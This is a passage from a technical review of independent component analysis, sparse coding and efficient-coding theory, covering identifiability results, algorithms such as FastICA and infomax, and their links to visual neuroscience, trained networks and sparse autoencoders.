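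The method cannot identify Gaussian sources because, after whitening, they form a round cloud with zero excess kurtosis in every direction, and every rotation gives independent components. The 16 equally common objects are a discrete example of the same problem.

Comon's identifiability theorem applies when the mixing matrix is square and invertible and the sources are independent and non-constant. The matrix can then be recovered, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian (as stated in Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*).

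The proof uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then any variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Each independent component that ICA finds is a weighted sum of the true sources, so a non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one component. The result still holds if one source is Gaussian, because once the other sources have each been matched to a component, only one component is left for it.

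The theorem applies only if independent sources exist. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives an example in which two signals depend on the same hidden angle, each with its own noise. The shared angle makes them dependent, so ICA cannot recover them perfectly from their mixtures. It still returns the least Gaussian directions it can find, and the user gets no warning that these are not the original signals.

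*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces independence with the weaker condition that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. The mixing matrix is still identifiable in most such cases, but non-Gaussianity alone no longer guarantees it.

### The FastICA algorithm

FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja describe, searches for the least Gaussian directions in centred and whitened data z. To find one component, it proceeds as follows:

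1. Choose a random direction w of length one.
2. Replace w with E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, where g is a nonlinear function and g′ is its derivative.
3. Rescale w to length one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the direction stops changing.

The choice g(u) = u³ corresponds to kurtosis. With this choice and exact averages, step 2 cubes the weight of each source in w and multiplies it by that source's kurtosis. For two sources of equal kurtosis, each round cubes the tangent of the angle between w and the nearer source. A search that starts 30 degrees away is 10.9 degrees away after one round, 0.41 degrees after two and 0.00002 degrees after three.

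Kurtosis works less well on real data because it is sensitive to outliers. In a sample of 1,000, one value ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10 to the average fourth power, while the whole average for a Gaussian is 3. Functions that grow more slowly, such as g(u) = tanh u, reduce this sensitivity.

FastICA finds further components by repeating the search and, after each iteration, subtracting from w its projections onto the directions already found. The components therefore always have zero covariance in the data used to find them. Their total correlation may still be well above zero if the data are not a linear mixture of independent sources.

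### Maximising information

Nadal and Parga (1994) and Bell and Sejnowski (1995) approached the problem through neural networks. Hyvärinen and Oja present a version in which each output unit computes a weighted sum yᵢ = wᵢᵀx and passes it through an S-shaped function φᵢ. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the joint entropy of the outputs. If there is almost no noise, all of this entropy comes from the input, so the method, known as infomax, also maximises the information the network transmits.

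The link to a factorial code follows from the definition of total correlation:

H(u₁, …, uₙ) = Σ H(uᵢ) − total correlation

If every output has a fixed range, the first term is largest when each output spreads its values evenly over that range. The second is smallest when the outputs are independent. A network that can do both will maximise its information by producing a factorial code. Substantial noise can change this conclusion, because two units carrying the same signal let a later stage average out some of the noise.

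Infomax supports Barlow's prediction that units will be independent, but not his prediction that few units will be active, because a unit that uses its whole range evenly is not sparse. However, applying a reversible function to each unit separately does not change their total correlation, so a designer could make the outputs sparser without making them less independent.

An output is spread evenly only if φᵢ matches the cumulative distribution of its input, so fixing φᵢ in advance means assuming something about the sources. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, this assumption can be rough. It only has to be right about whether a source has heavier tails than a Gaussian or is flatter, but getting that wrong gives completely wrong results.

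### Nonlinear mixtures

Comon's theorem does not extend to mixtures of the form x = f(s), where f is an arbitrary invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that such data always have independent components, but that these are not unique.

A simple construction converts any two continuous variables, such as people's height and weight, into two independent units without losing information. One unit is a person's height percentile, and the other is their weight percentile among people of the same height. The second unit is evenly spread at every height, so the two are independent. Starting with weight instead gives a different pair of independent units. Neither pair necessarily corresponds to the causes of height and weight, such as genes and diet.

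Independence alone does not identify the sources, even when the data come from independent sources. Suppose two sources are each stretched separately until their distributions are Gaussian and together they form a round cloud. Rotating every point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged. The new coordinates are therefore still independent, but each one mixes both sources. Locatello and colleagues later found the same ambiguity in networks trained to disentangle images.

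Identifiability therefore requires further assumptions, and one solution is to observe an auxiliary variable u alongside the data. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner assume that the sources are independent once u is known, and that u affects their distributions strongly and in sufficiently varied ways. This variable could be the time of a recording or, as *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) suggests, a second view of the same object.

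Suppose two speakers get louder and quieter at different times. A swirl that leaves the units independent in one minute will generally make them dependent in another, when the relative loudness has changed. Requiring independence in every minute therefore rules out the swirl. To find the sources, the researchers train a network to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs with a randomly chosen u. If the conditions hold, the network's hidden units recover the sources, except that each may have been stretched by its own reversible function. The proof assumes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the proof does not establish how many observations practitioners need.

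Another solution is to restrict the mixing function. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) keeps the original assumption of independent sources and needs no auxiliary variable, but allows only certain patterns of influence between the sources and the observed variables.

Labels can also supply the missing information. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which shows that if a network trained to classify reaches the lowest possible loss, its activations are a linear function of the sources, however nonlinear the process that generated the data. The theorem assumes that the sources lie on a sphere, clustered by category, and that there are as many sources as dimensions.

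This is a prediction about what trained networks represent, but it does not depend on redundancy reduction, because the network learns from the labels. It also does not imply that individual units are interpretable, since each unit can be a linear mixture of many sources. Klindt and colleagues also report a small test of linearity. In one example, a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball added up to approximately its activations for a picture of both. In ten further examples, this held for the activations but not for the pixels.

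### More sources than dimensions

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, its mixing matrix has no inverse, so finding the features' directions and finding which features are active become separate problems. Wang and Seigal explain that the mixing matrix may still be recoverable, but that it no longer determines the sources.

The directions are identifiable if no source is Gaussian and no two directions are parallel. A single Gaussian source, which was harmless before, can now make them unidentifiable. For example, take three sources in a plane, with two non-Gaussian sources along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a Gaussian one along (1, 1). Wang and Seigal show that such data can have the same distribution as data from a model whose Gaussian source lies along (1, 2). They prove that when one source may be Gaussian, nearly all mixing matrices with n rows are identifiable with up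 to n(n − 1)/2 sources and unidentifiable with more, apart from some borderline cases. In 100 dimensions the limit is 4,950 sources.

Even when the directions are known, the strengths of the features remain undetermined. For example, the three directions at 120 degrees in a plane cancel when all three features are equally active. An activation of length 1 along the first direction could therefore mean that the features have strengths 1, 0 and 0, or 2, 1 and 1, or 5, 4 and 4. Sparsity resolves the ambiguity, because only the first of these explanations uses a single feature. That explanation also has the smallest total strength, so the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would favour it.

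Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives general conditions for this kind of recovery. If at most K of N features are active at once and their directions are known, a method can recover their strengths with high probability when the number of dimensions M exceeds a constant times K log(N/K). If the constant is one and the logarithm is natural, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold a million features as long as no more than about 540 were active together. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, would need 102 dimensions but had 100. By this rough estimate, the data are close to the limit of what any method could recover.

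In practice researchers do not know the directions either, so sparse coding estimates both the directions and the strengths. It alternates between finding sparse strengths for the current directions and adjusting the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) and Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved that, under suitable conditions, the solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the features.

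Geometry helps explain why. If only one feature is active at a time, the data lie along lines, and each line gives one feature's direction. If two are active at a time, the data lie in planes. Two planes that share a feature meet along that feature's direction, so different combinations reveal the individual features. But if two features are only ever active together, the data determine their common plane but not their separate directions within it.

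Under this argument, two features can be identifiable even if they are strongly correlated, provided that each sometimes appears without the other. This requirement is more plausible for language models than independence, because topics and grammatical properties are often related.

The theorems do not guarantee that an SAE will find the unique solution. Finding the sparsest strengths is computationally hard in general, and an SAE's encoder estimates them with only one linear step followed by ReLU. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof by O'Neill and colleagues that such an encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery, and experiments in which more complex encoders recovered the codes better and gave more interpretable results. They suggest that this weakness could explain why SAEs do not always find the same features in different networks.

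Klindt and colleagues also assume that a true source is more interpretable than any mixture of sources. For example, a unit that responds only to elephants should be easier to interpret than one that responds to both elephants and balls. This is plausible when the sources are familiar objects, but it does not follow from any of the theorems.

### Do ICA algorithms select independent components or sparse ones?

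Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, and researchers use ICA to divide the recordings into maps of separate activity. In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued that the two most popular ICA algorithms, infomax and FastICA, worked well on these data because the maps were sparse, rather than because they were independent.

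They tested this with artificial maps on a grid of 100 by 100 points. Each map had a rectangular active region, where values tended to be higher than in the background. They mixed two such maps in two different proportions and checked whether the algorithms could separate them. Moving one rectangle changed how much the active regions overlapped. Rectangles that cover 15% and 20% of the grid, for example, give independent maps when they overlap on 3% of it.

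In one version of the test, infomax and FastICA failed to separate the independent maps but succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap, even though the maps were then dependent. A more flexible algorithm, which also estimated the shape of each source's distribution, did better on the independent maps. When the rectangles covered only 4% and 5% of the grid, infomax and FastICA succeeded regardless of how much they overlapped.

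Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people watching two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disc. The wedges were independent within the disc when they overlapped on a ninth of it, but the algorithms did little or no better with this arrangement than with the others. In most cases, the algorithms did better when the analysis covered the whole brain, where the active areas were a smaller proportion of the total, than when it covered only the region that responded to the disc.

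In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied that changing the size of the rectangles had also changed the distribution of the sources, because an ICA source is the whole map, including its background. For the medium and large rectangles, the distribution had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. The standard form of infomax assumes a single peak and heavy tails, so its failure was unsurprising.

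Calhoun and colleagues repeated the test using only independent sources and added a very large active region. The table gives the separation error, which is 0 for a perfect result and 1 when each output mixes both sources equally. They count an error below 0.1 as good. ICA-EBM is a more flexible algorithm that can handle both heavy-tailed and flat distributions.

| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax for heavy tails | Infomax for flat distributions | ICA-EBM |
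|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.950 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.976 | 0.015 |

FastICA and standard infomax did best on the very large region, which is the least sparse of the four by the definition Daubechies and colleagues used. Calhoun and colleagues also re-examined an example in which the algorithms had apparently separated Gaussian sources because the sources were sparse. But each source's distribution was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which is not Gaussian, and its excess kurtosis was above 3.

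The reply shows that the shape of the distribution explains the failures better than a lack of sparsity does, but it is less convincing as evidence that sparsity is irrelevant. When most of a map is active, little of it is background, so the map is sparse when measured from its typical value instead of from the background. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity depends on the choice of zero point. They tested only independent sources, so their results do not explain the success with dependent maps, and they did not repeat the experiment with the wedges.

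The pair of variables that became independent after a turn of 45 degrees shows that the choice of algorithm can matter. Before the turn, the variables are sparse but dependent, since one of the two is zero in every sample. After the turn, neither is ever zero. FastICA with the kurtosis function would return the independent version, where the absolute kurtosis is greatest. Infomax with a function designed for heavy-tailed variables would return the sparse version, leaving the full bit of total correlation. Researchers who apply ICA to a language model therefore need to measure how much dependence remains between the components.

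## Natural images, the visual system and the filters that efficient coding predicts

Researchers have tested Barlow's principle most thoroughly on photographs of natural scenes. They can measure the redundancy among the pixels, work out which filters would reduce it, and compare those filters with the ones in animals' visual systems. A filter is a set of weights, one per pixel, and its response to an image is the weighted sum of the pixel values. A neuron's receptive field is the corresponding pattern of light and dark that makes it fire.

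### The statistics of natural images

Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, with gradual changes in brightness at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. In natural images, the amplitude of these waves falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency (Dodds, 2018, *Statistical learning models of sensory processing and implications of biological constraints*). Their power, the square of the amplitude, therefore falls roughly as 1/f², so nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness.

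A 1/f² spectrum looks the same at every scale. The number of distinct waves between f and 2f grows as f², which exactly offsets the fall in power per wave, so every such band has the same total power. If a photographer steps back until everything appears half as large, the spectrum of the picture hardly changes. Averaged over many photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them and very little on where they are in the frame.

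The spectrum contains no information about edges. Shifting each wave in a photograph by a random amount leaves the spectrum unchanged but turns the picture into something like cloud. Edges show up in the responses of Gabor filters, which are short stretches of a wave that fade out towards the sides. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) describes these responses as typically mostly small, with occasional strong ones where the filter lands on an edge.

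According to Dodds, the responses of such filters approximately follow a Laplace distribution. A Laplace variable is more than four standard deviations from its mean about once in 290 samples, compared with about once in 16,000 for a Gaussian variable.

### Whitening and the retina

Retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, often have centre-surround receptive fields. Light on a small spot excites the cell and light on the ring around it inhibits the cell, or the reverse. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs explained this in 1982 as a form of prediction. The surround provides a weighted average of the neighbouring signals, which is a good estimate of the signal in the centre, and the cell transmits only the difference. If the centre has a brightness of 103 and the weighted average is 100, the cell sends 3. It can then use its whole output range for small differences, which makes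 them easier to detect against noise added later in the pathway.

Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich derived a similar filter from the power spectrum. To whiten an image whose amplitude falls as 1/f, a filter must amplify each wave in proportion to its frequency f. But the random arrival of photons and the photoreceptors themselves add noise, which has roughly equal power at all frequencies. The signal is weak at high frequencies, so full whitening would mostly amplify noise there. In his review *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, Atick (1992) points out that removing all the redundancy is a mistake when there is noise, because redundancy distinguishes signal from noise.

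A simplified calculation shows the compromise. Let the signal power be 1/f² and the noise power n². The best linear filter for removing noise multiplies each frequency by signal/(signal + noise), which is 1/(1 + n²f²). Whitening the signal multiplies it by f. The combined gain is

gain = f / (1 + n²f²)

and it is greatest at f = 1/n, where signal and noise are equally strong.

| Frequency | Gain in bright light (n = 0.1) | Gain in dim light (n = 0.5) |
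|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

A filter that passes middle frequencies and weakens low and high ones can have a centre-surround shape. In dim light the best frequency is lower, so the cell should average over a larger area. Srinivasan and colleagues predicted that the surround should also become weaker and more diffuse as the light fades, and confirmed this in neurons of the fly's eye. The prediction is impressive because the theory was not fitted to those measurements. It also shows that the theory is about efficient transmission under noise, not just redundancy reduction.

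Image statistics alone do not determine the filters, because whitening leaves the rotation open and most rotations give filters that look nothing like a ganglion cell's receptive field. The centre-surround shape comes from symmetric whitening, the C^(−1/2) transformation, which keeps each output as close as possible to its own pixel. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) suggest that this could help the nervous system keep its wiring short. That is a plausible reason for choosing this rotation, but it is unrelated to redundancy.

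### Why PCA finds gratings and ICA finds edges

In the primary visual cortex, or V1, many neurons, called simple cells, respond to an edge or bar at a particular position and angle. Covariance cannot explain this preference. Atick thought that pairwise correlations were enough to explain the retina but that explaining the cortex would require knowledge of more complex regularities.

PCA uses only covariance, and when applied to patches of natural images it finds gratings, meaning waves that extend across the whole patch. The cause is that covariance is the same at every position. Take four pixels in a ring, each with a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.8 with its two neighbours and 0.7 with the pixel opposite. The principal components are

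- (1, 1, 1, 1), with a variance of 3.3;
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with a variance of 0.3;
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with a variance of 0.1.

These are waves that go round the ring zero times, once and twice. Changing the covariances would change the variances but not the waves, as long as every pixel still had the same relation to its neighbours. PCA therefore gives almost no information about the pictures beyond their spectrum.

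Olshausen and Field (1996) used sparse coding instead, treating each patch as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary. In the version Dodds describes, training minimises essentially the same loss as in a sparse autoencoder, but there is no encoder. After training on natural images, the dictionary elements were localised, oriented and limited to a band of frequencies, like the receptive fields of V1 simple cells. Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters in 1997 by applying ICA to natural scenes.

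Both methods favour heavy-tailed responses, which explains why they don't produce gratings. A filter that covers the whole patch sums contributions from many unrelated parts of the scene, so its responses tend towards a Gaussian distribution. One that covers only a short piece of edge barely responds to most patches but responds strongly to a few.

Dodds also found a possible reason why the visual system whitens its input before detecting edges. A sparse coding model whose connections change using only local information, as real synapses are thought to do, learned sparse features only if its input was already whitened. This would give the retina's decorrelation a purpose besides saving capacity, although the evidence comes from a model rather than an animal.

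### How much redundancy edge filters remove

If V1 has edge filters because they reduce redundancy, they should reduce it by a useful amount. Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage over decorrelation alone ranged from less than 5%, which Matthias Bethge reported for grey images in 2006, to more than 100%. Eichhorn and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement using the colour photographs that had given the largest advantage.

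They cut about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from the photographs and compared four linear transformations that remove every covariance and differ only in the rotation that follows. They measured how much each transformation reduced total correlation. The baseline was whitening with a random rotation, whose filters have no regular shape. It reduced total correlation by 4.07 bits per dimension for colour patches and 3.13 for grey ones, and the table shows how much more the others reduced it.

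| Transformation | Shape of the filters | Extra reduction, colour | Extra reduction, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening | Centre-surround | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| PCA | Gratings | 0.063 | 0.035 |
| ICA | Localised edges | 0.135 | 0.077 |

ICA reduced total correlation the most, as expected, because it searches for the rotation that minimizes it. But its advantage over a random rotation was only 3.2% of its total reduction for colour and 2.4% for grey. The percentages were about the same for larger patches. ICA did worse than PCA on another test, which measured how accurately the pixels could be rebuilt from a limited number of bits.

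The percentages are small partly because the covariance between neighbouring pixels is so large. A fairer estimate comes from another model in the same work, in which whitened patches have the same density in every direction from the centre. Its two parameters describe how the patches' distances from the centre are distributed. This model predicted new colour patches better than the random-whitening code by 0.28 bits per dimension, compared with 0.16 for ICA. At least 0.28 bits of dependence per dimension must therefore remain after random whitening, and ICA removes 0.135 bits of this, or at most about half. For grey patches the share is about a quarter.

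Edge filters thus remove some of the redundancy that covariance does not capture, but a model that ignores filter shape describes the images better. Eichhorn and colleagues concluded that orientation selectivity is unlikely to be critical for reducing redundancy. However, they tested linear codes with as many units as pixels, whereas V1 is nonlinear and has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres.

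The four codes also differ in how easy they are to interpret. An ICA filter can be described simply, for example as a vertical edge near the top left, but a filter from a random rotation has no simple description. The most independent code is one of the easiest to interpret, which favours Barlow's principle. But its redundancy differs by only about 3% from that of the least interpretable code, so low total correlation is a poor guide to whether people will understand the units.

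### The dependence between filter outputs

Most of the redundancy that remains after whitening comes from shared contrast. Suppose two filters have outputs u = cg and v = ch, where g and h are independent unit-variance Gaussians and c is the contrast of the scene, which is equally often 1 or 3. The covariance of u and v is zero, but the average of u²v² is 41, whereas it would be 25 if u and v were independent. When one filter responds strongly, whether positively or negatively, the other probably does too.

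Each output also has an excess kurtosis of 1.92, even though neither g nor h has heavy tails. Every rotation of the pair has the same kurtosis, so ICA cannot distinguish between rotations. Heavy-tailed responses are therefore weak evidence that a filter recovers an independent source. Real images cannot have exactly this rotational symmetry, because ICA finds edges in them, but the success of the round-cloud model suggests that they come close.

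No rotation can remove this dependence, which Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) reported between the outputs of neighbouring filters on natural images and sounds. They greatly reduced it by dividing each filter's rectified response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' responses, with weights chosen to suit the statistics of natural signals. The resulting units also reproduced nonlinear behaviour that physiologists had measured in V1 and the auditory nerve. For example, a neuron's response to its preferred pattern weakens when other patterns appear nearby. Barlow's principle explains more here than it does with linear filters, because it accounts for behaviour that a description of the filters alone would leave out.

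Recordings show that a good deal of redundancy remains in the cortex. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice viewing natural images. When they applied PCA to the responses, the variance of the nth component fell approximately as 1/n. If the neurons had been decorrelated and equally variable, all the components would have had the same variance. The pattern persisted with whitened images, so it was not simply a result of the 1/f² spectrum of natural images.

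They offered a mathematical reason for it. If the variances fell more slowly than about 1/n, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the activity of the whole population. On this view, the cortex spreads its activity over as many dimensions as it can while still giving similar responses to similar images, which requires some redundancy.

### Edge filters in networks trained on labels

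Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, also learn edge filters. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned them in its first layer while being trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its training objective did not explicitly reward sparse or independent units.

In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) compared these filters with those that ICA learns from ImageNet patches and found them similar. They also measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses as three convolutional networks trained. The kurtosis began near zero, as expected with random weights, and rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, edge filters formed during the same period.

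The resemblance could mean that classification networks reduce redundancy, or that edge filters are useful for many purposes. An experiment in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* narrows down the cause. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to distinguish two kinds of artificial 28-by-28-pixel images, those in which brightness varied quickly across the image and those in which it varied slowly. Each neuron was connected to every pixel, so the design did not favour local filters. The network reached more than 98% accuracy, and about half of its neurons developed receptive fields confined to a small area.

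The researchers then replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same covariance but no sharp edges. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the localised receptive fields disappeared and the neurons learned combinations of waves, much as PCA does. The localised filters therefore depended on structure beyond covariance, as they do in ICA, even though the network was not trained for independence.

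Such a network is not necessarily carrying out ICA. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) analysed the same kind of task mathematically for a single neuron and checked their predictions on larger networks. They found that the neuron learned a localised field when the distribution of individual pixel values was flat or had two peaks, with clearly negative excess kurtosis, and a wave when the distribution had heavy tails.

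ICA does not make this distinction, because it looks for any departure from a Gaussian. FastICA still found localised filters on artificial data with a pixel kurtosis of 7.66, while networks trained on data with a kurtosis of 3.28 did not. Lufkin and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a neuron of this kind learns only waves if the data have an elliptical distribution, however heavy its tails. Methods that give the same filters on one kind of data can therefore differ on another, so similar filters do not prove a shared objective. However, the artificial images are much simpler than photographs, and the filters learned from them had no preferred orientation.

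Ricci and colleagues use ICA as a simplified model of how networks learn features, and ask how much data such learning requires. Their test data are Gaussian in every direction but one, which the algorithm has to find. The table gives the number of samples needed in d dimensions, with an example for patches of 64 by 64 pixels that ignores constant factors.

| Method | Samples needed | With d = 4,096 |
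|---|---|---|
| FastICA | d⁴ | 280 trillion |
| Stochastic gradient descent | about d³ | 69 billion |
| Gradient descent on a smoothed loss | about d² | 17 million |

Stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains deep networks, adjusts the weights a little after each sample or small batch. It does better than FastICA here, and its smoothed version reaches the best rate known to be possible for an efficient algorithm. Real photographs were easier than the theory suggests. FastICA made no progress on ImageNet with 2d patches but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², probably because images are so strongly non-Gaussian. These results help explain why edge filters appear early in training and in so many networks. The analysis covers only a single direction in a single layer, so it does not explain what the later layers learn.

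### Bottlenecks, depth and prediction

Other experiments varied the network instead of the images. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) trained networks to classify small greyscale photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The first two layers stood for the retina and the rest for the brain. The researchers varied the number of channels (filters applied across the whole image) in the second layer and trained ten networks of each design.

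With 32 channels, the second layer learned mostly oriented filters. With four, two or one, it learned centre-surround filters, and oriented ones appeared in the third layer, which again had 32 channels. This is the order found in mammals, whose optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the cortex has neurons. Centre-surround fields still appeared when the researchers let every neuron in the bottleneck have its own filter, so the effect depended on the number of neurons rather than the number of filter types.

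The result partly supports efficient coding, because a limit on the number of neurons is the kind of constraint that would make compression worthwhile, although Barlow had come to doubt that compression was the purpose of sensory coding. It also weakens the case for efficient coding, because the networks were trained only to name objects, and their objective included neither whitening nor preserving information.

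Lindsey and colleagues also varied the number of layers after the bottleneck. With many layers, the artificial retina passed on a nearly linear and fairly complete version of the image. As the number fell, the retina became more nonlinear and discarded more of the image, but its output separated the object classes better. They suggest that animals differ in the same way. A frog has a small brain and benefits from a retina that detects particular things, while a primate's cortex can do the detecting. Barlow's "password" detectors and his redundancy-reducing relays would then be two ends of a range, and an animal's position on it would depend on how much processing follows the retina.

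Zenari, Burnham and colleagues (2026) have since derived centre-surround filters from another objective. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation*, they trained a model to find the changes in a moving image that best predict the changes that follow. It learned centre-surround filters of both polarities, each kind covering the whole image, without any penalty for activity or energy use. The method does whiten the past and future signals before comparing them, so decorrelation still plays a part. The images consisted of patches of uniform brightness separated by sharp boundaries, and because they were one-dimensional, they could not have produced oriented filters.

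In *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, Slapik (2025) extended the work on depth to the first layer of colour-image networks. Slapik trained ten networks at each depth from two to five layers on CIFAR-10 and recorded how their first-layer filters responded to new images. The filters of the two-layer networks had the highest kurtosis, meaning they responded strongly to a few images and weakly to the rest. They also showed the strongest preference for a single class of object, and a linear classifier could identify objects more accurately from their responses. The first-layer filters of deeper networks were more general. All the networks had the same training images and task, so the redundancy of the input cannot account for the difference.

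## Controlled experiments with known causes: independence, range and separate units

No one has a complete list of the sources behind a photograph, so experiments on natural images cannot show whether a network represents each source with its own unit. Researchers can test this by generating data from sources they choose. They can also make the sources dependent in a particular way and check whether the units begin to mix them.

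### Units that cannot be negative and cost energy

A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that these constraints can lead each unit to represent a single source. Their first theorem concerns linear codes, in which a unit's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, the bias. The theorem assumes that the sources are independent, with means of zero, equal variances and values between −a and a. A code's energy is the average sum of its units' squared activities. Among all non-negative codes with the same total variance, in those with the least energy each unit responds to at most one source.

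The reason is that mixed units need larger biases. Take two units that each mix two sources:

z₁ = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ + b and z₂ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ + b

Because the sources are independent, both terms of a unit can reach their lowest values together, and their sum is then −1.4a. Each unit therefore needs a bias of 1.4a to stay non-negative. A unit's energy is its variance plus the square of its bias, so the biases add 3.92a² to the total energy. Two separate units, s₁ + a and s₂ + a, have the same total variance, but their biases add only 2a².

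The mixed and separate codes are both decorrelated, since one is a rotation of the other. ICA would choose the less Gaussian code, but here the choice depends on which code uses less energy. The theorem does not conflict with Comon's result about Gaussian sources, because a source with a limited range cannot be Gaussian.

A second theorem covers networks that receive only linear mixtures of the sources and have to reconstruct them. It requires the sources' directions in the input to be orthogonal and equally long. The published version was wrong. Whittington and colleagues have since given a counterexample to it and added the assumptions that the code is a linear function of the sources and that the total size of the output weights is fixed.

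They also trained networks on mixtures of six independent, evenly spread sources. The training loss penalised negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. The weight penalty stops a network from shrinking its activity and compensating with larger weights. With all three penalties, a linear network developed a separate group of units for each source, but removing any one penalty caused the units to mix the sources. Sparsity constraints did not separate the sources either.

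Networks with five hidden layers had separate units in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures of the sources. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers mixed the sources and only the later ones separated them. Whittington and colleagues suggest that units can separate the sources only after earlier layers have undone the nonlinearity.

### Range independence

These theorems assume independent sources, as Barlow's ideal code has independent units. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, by Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), shows that independence is a stronger condition than necessary. They studied a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes the sources s as units z and then recovers them exactly:

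z = W_in s + b_in, s = W_out z + b_out, z ≥ 0

It has more units than sources, and minimises the average of ‖z‖² plus λ times the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose that two uncorrelated sources have means of zero and run from −1 to 1. A mixed unit s₁ + s₂ + b has an energy equal to the two sources' variances plus b². The separate units s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1 have an energy equal to the same variances plus 2. The comparison is therefore between b² and 2:

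- If both sources can reach −1 together, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, which costs 4. Separate units are cheaper.
- If the lowest value of s₁ + s₂ in the data is −1.2, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, which costs 1.44. Mixing is cheaper.

The two options use the same amount of energy when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41. A single mixed unit could not replace both separate units, because the network has to recover both sources. But where mixing uses less energy, the network can save energy by moving a little of each separate unit's activity into a mixed unit.

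A set of 24 samples with a lowest sum of −1.2 illustrates this.

| s₁ | s₂ | Number of samples | Mixed unit | Separate units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 and 0.8 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 and 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 0 and 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 1.2 | 2 and 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3.2 | 2 and 2 |

Both sources have a mean of zero, and their covariance is zero. The mixed unit has an average energy of 3.04, compared with 3.6 for the separate units. With one added sample in which both sources are −1, the best code has separate units instead.

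The general theorem makes the same comparison for every possible mixture. Let each source have a mean of zero, with its sign chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The best code has separate units if and only if, for every set of weights w,

(min Σ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

where the middle sum runs over all pairs of different sources, counted in both orders. The left side is what the mixed unit costs, and the right side is what separate units cost, after subtracting the variances that both have in common. If the inequality fails for even one set of weights, at least some units in the best code are mixed. The constant λ does not appear, so the strength of the weight penalty makes no difference.

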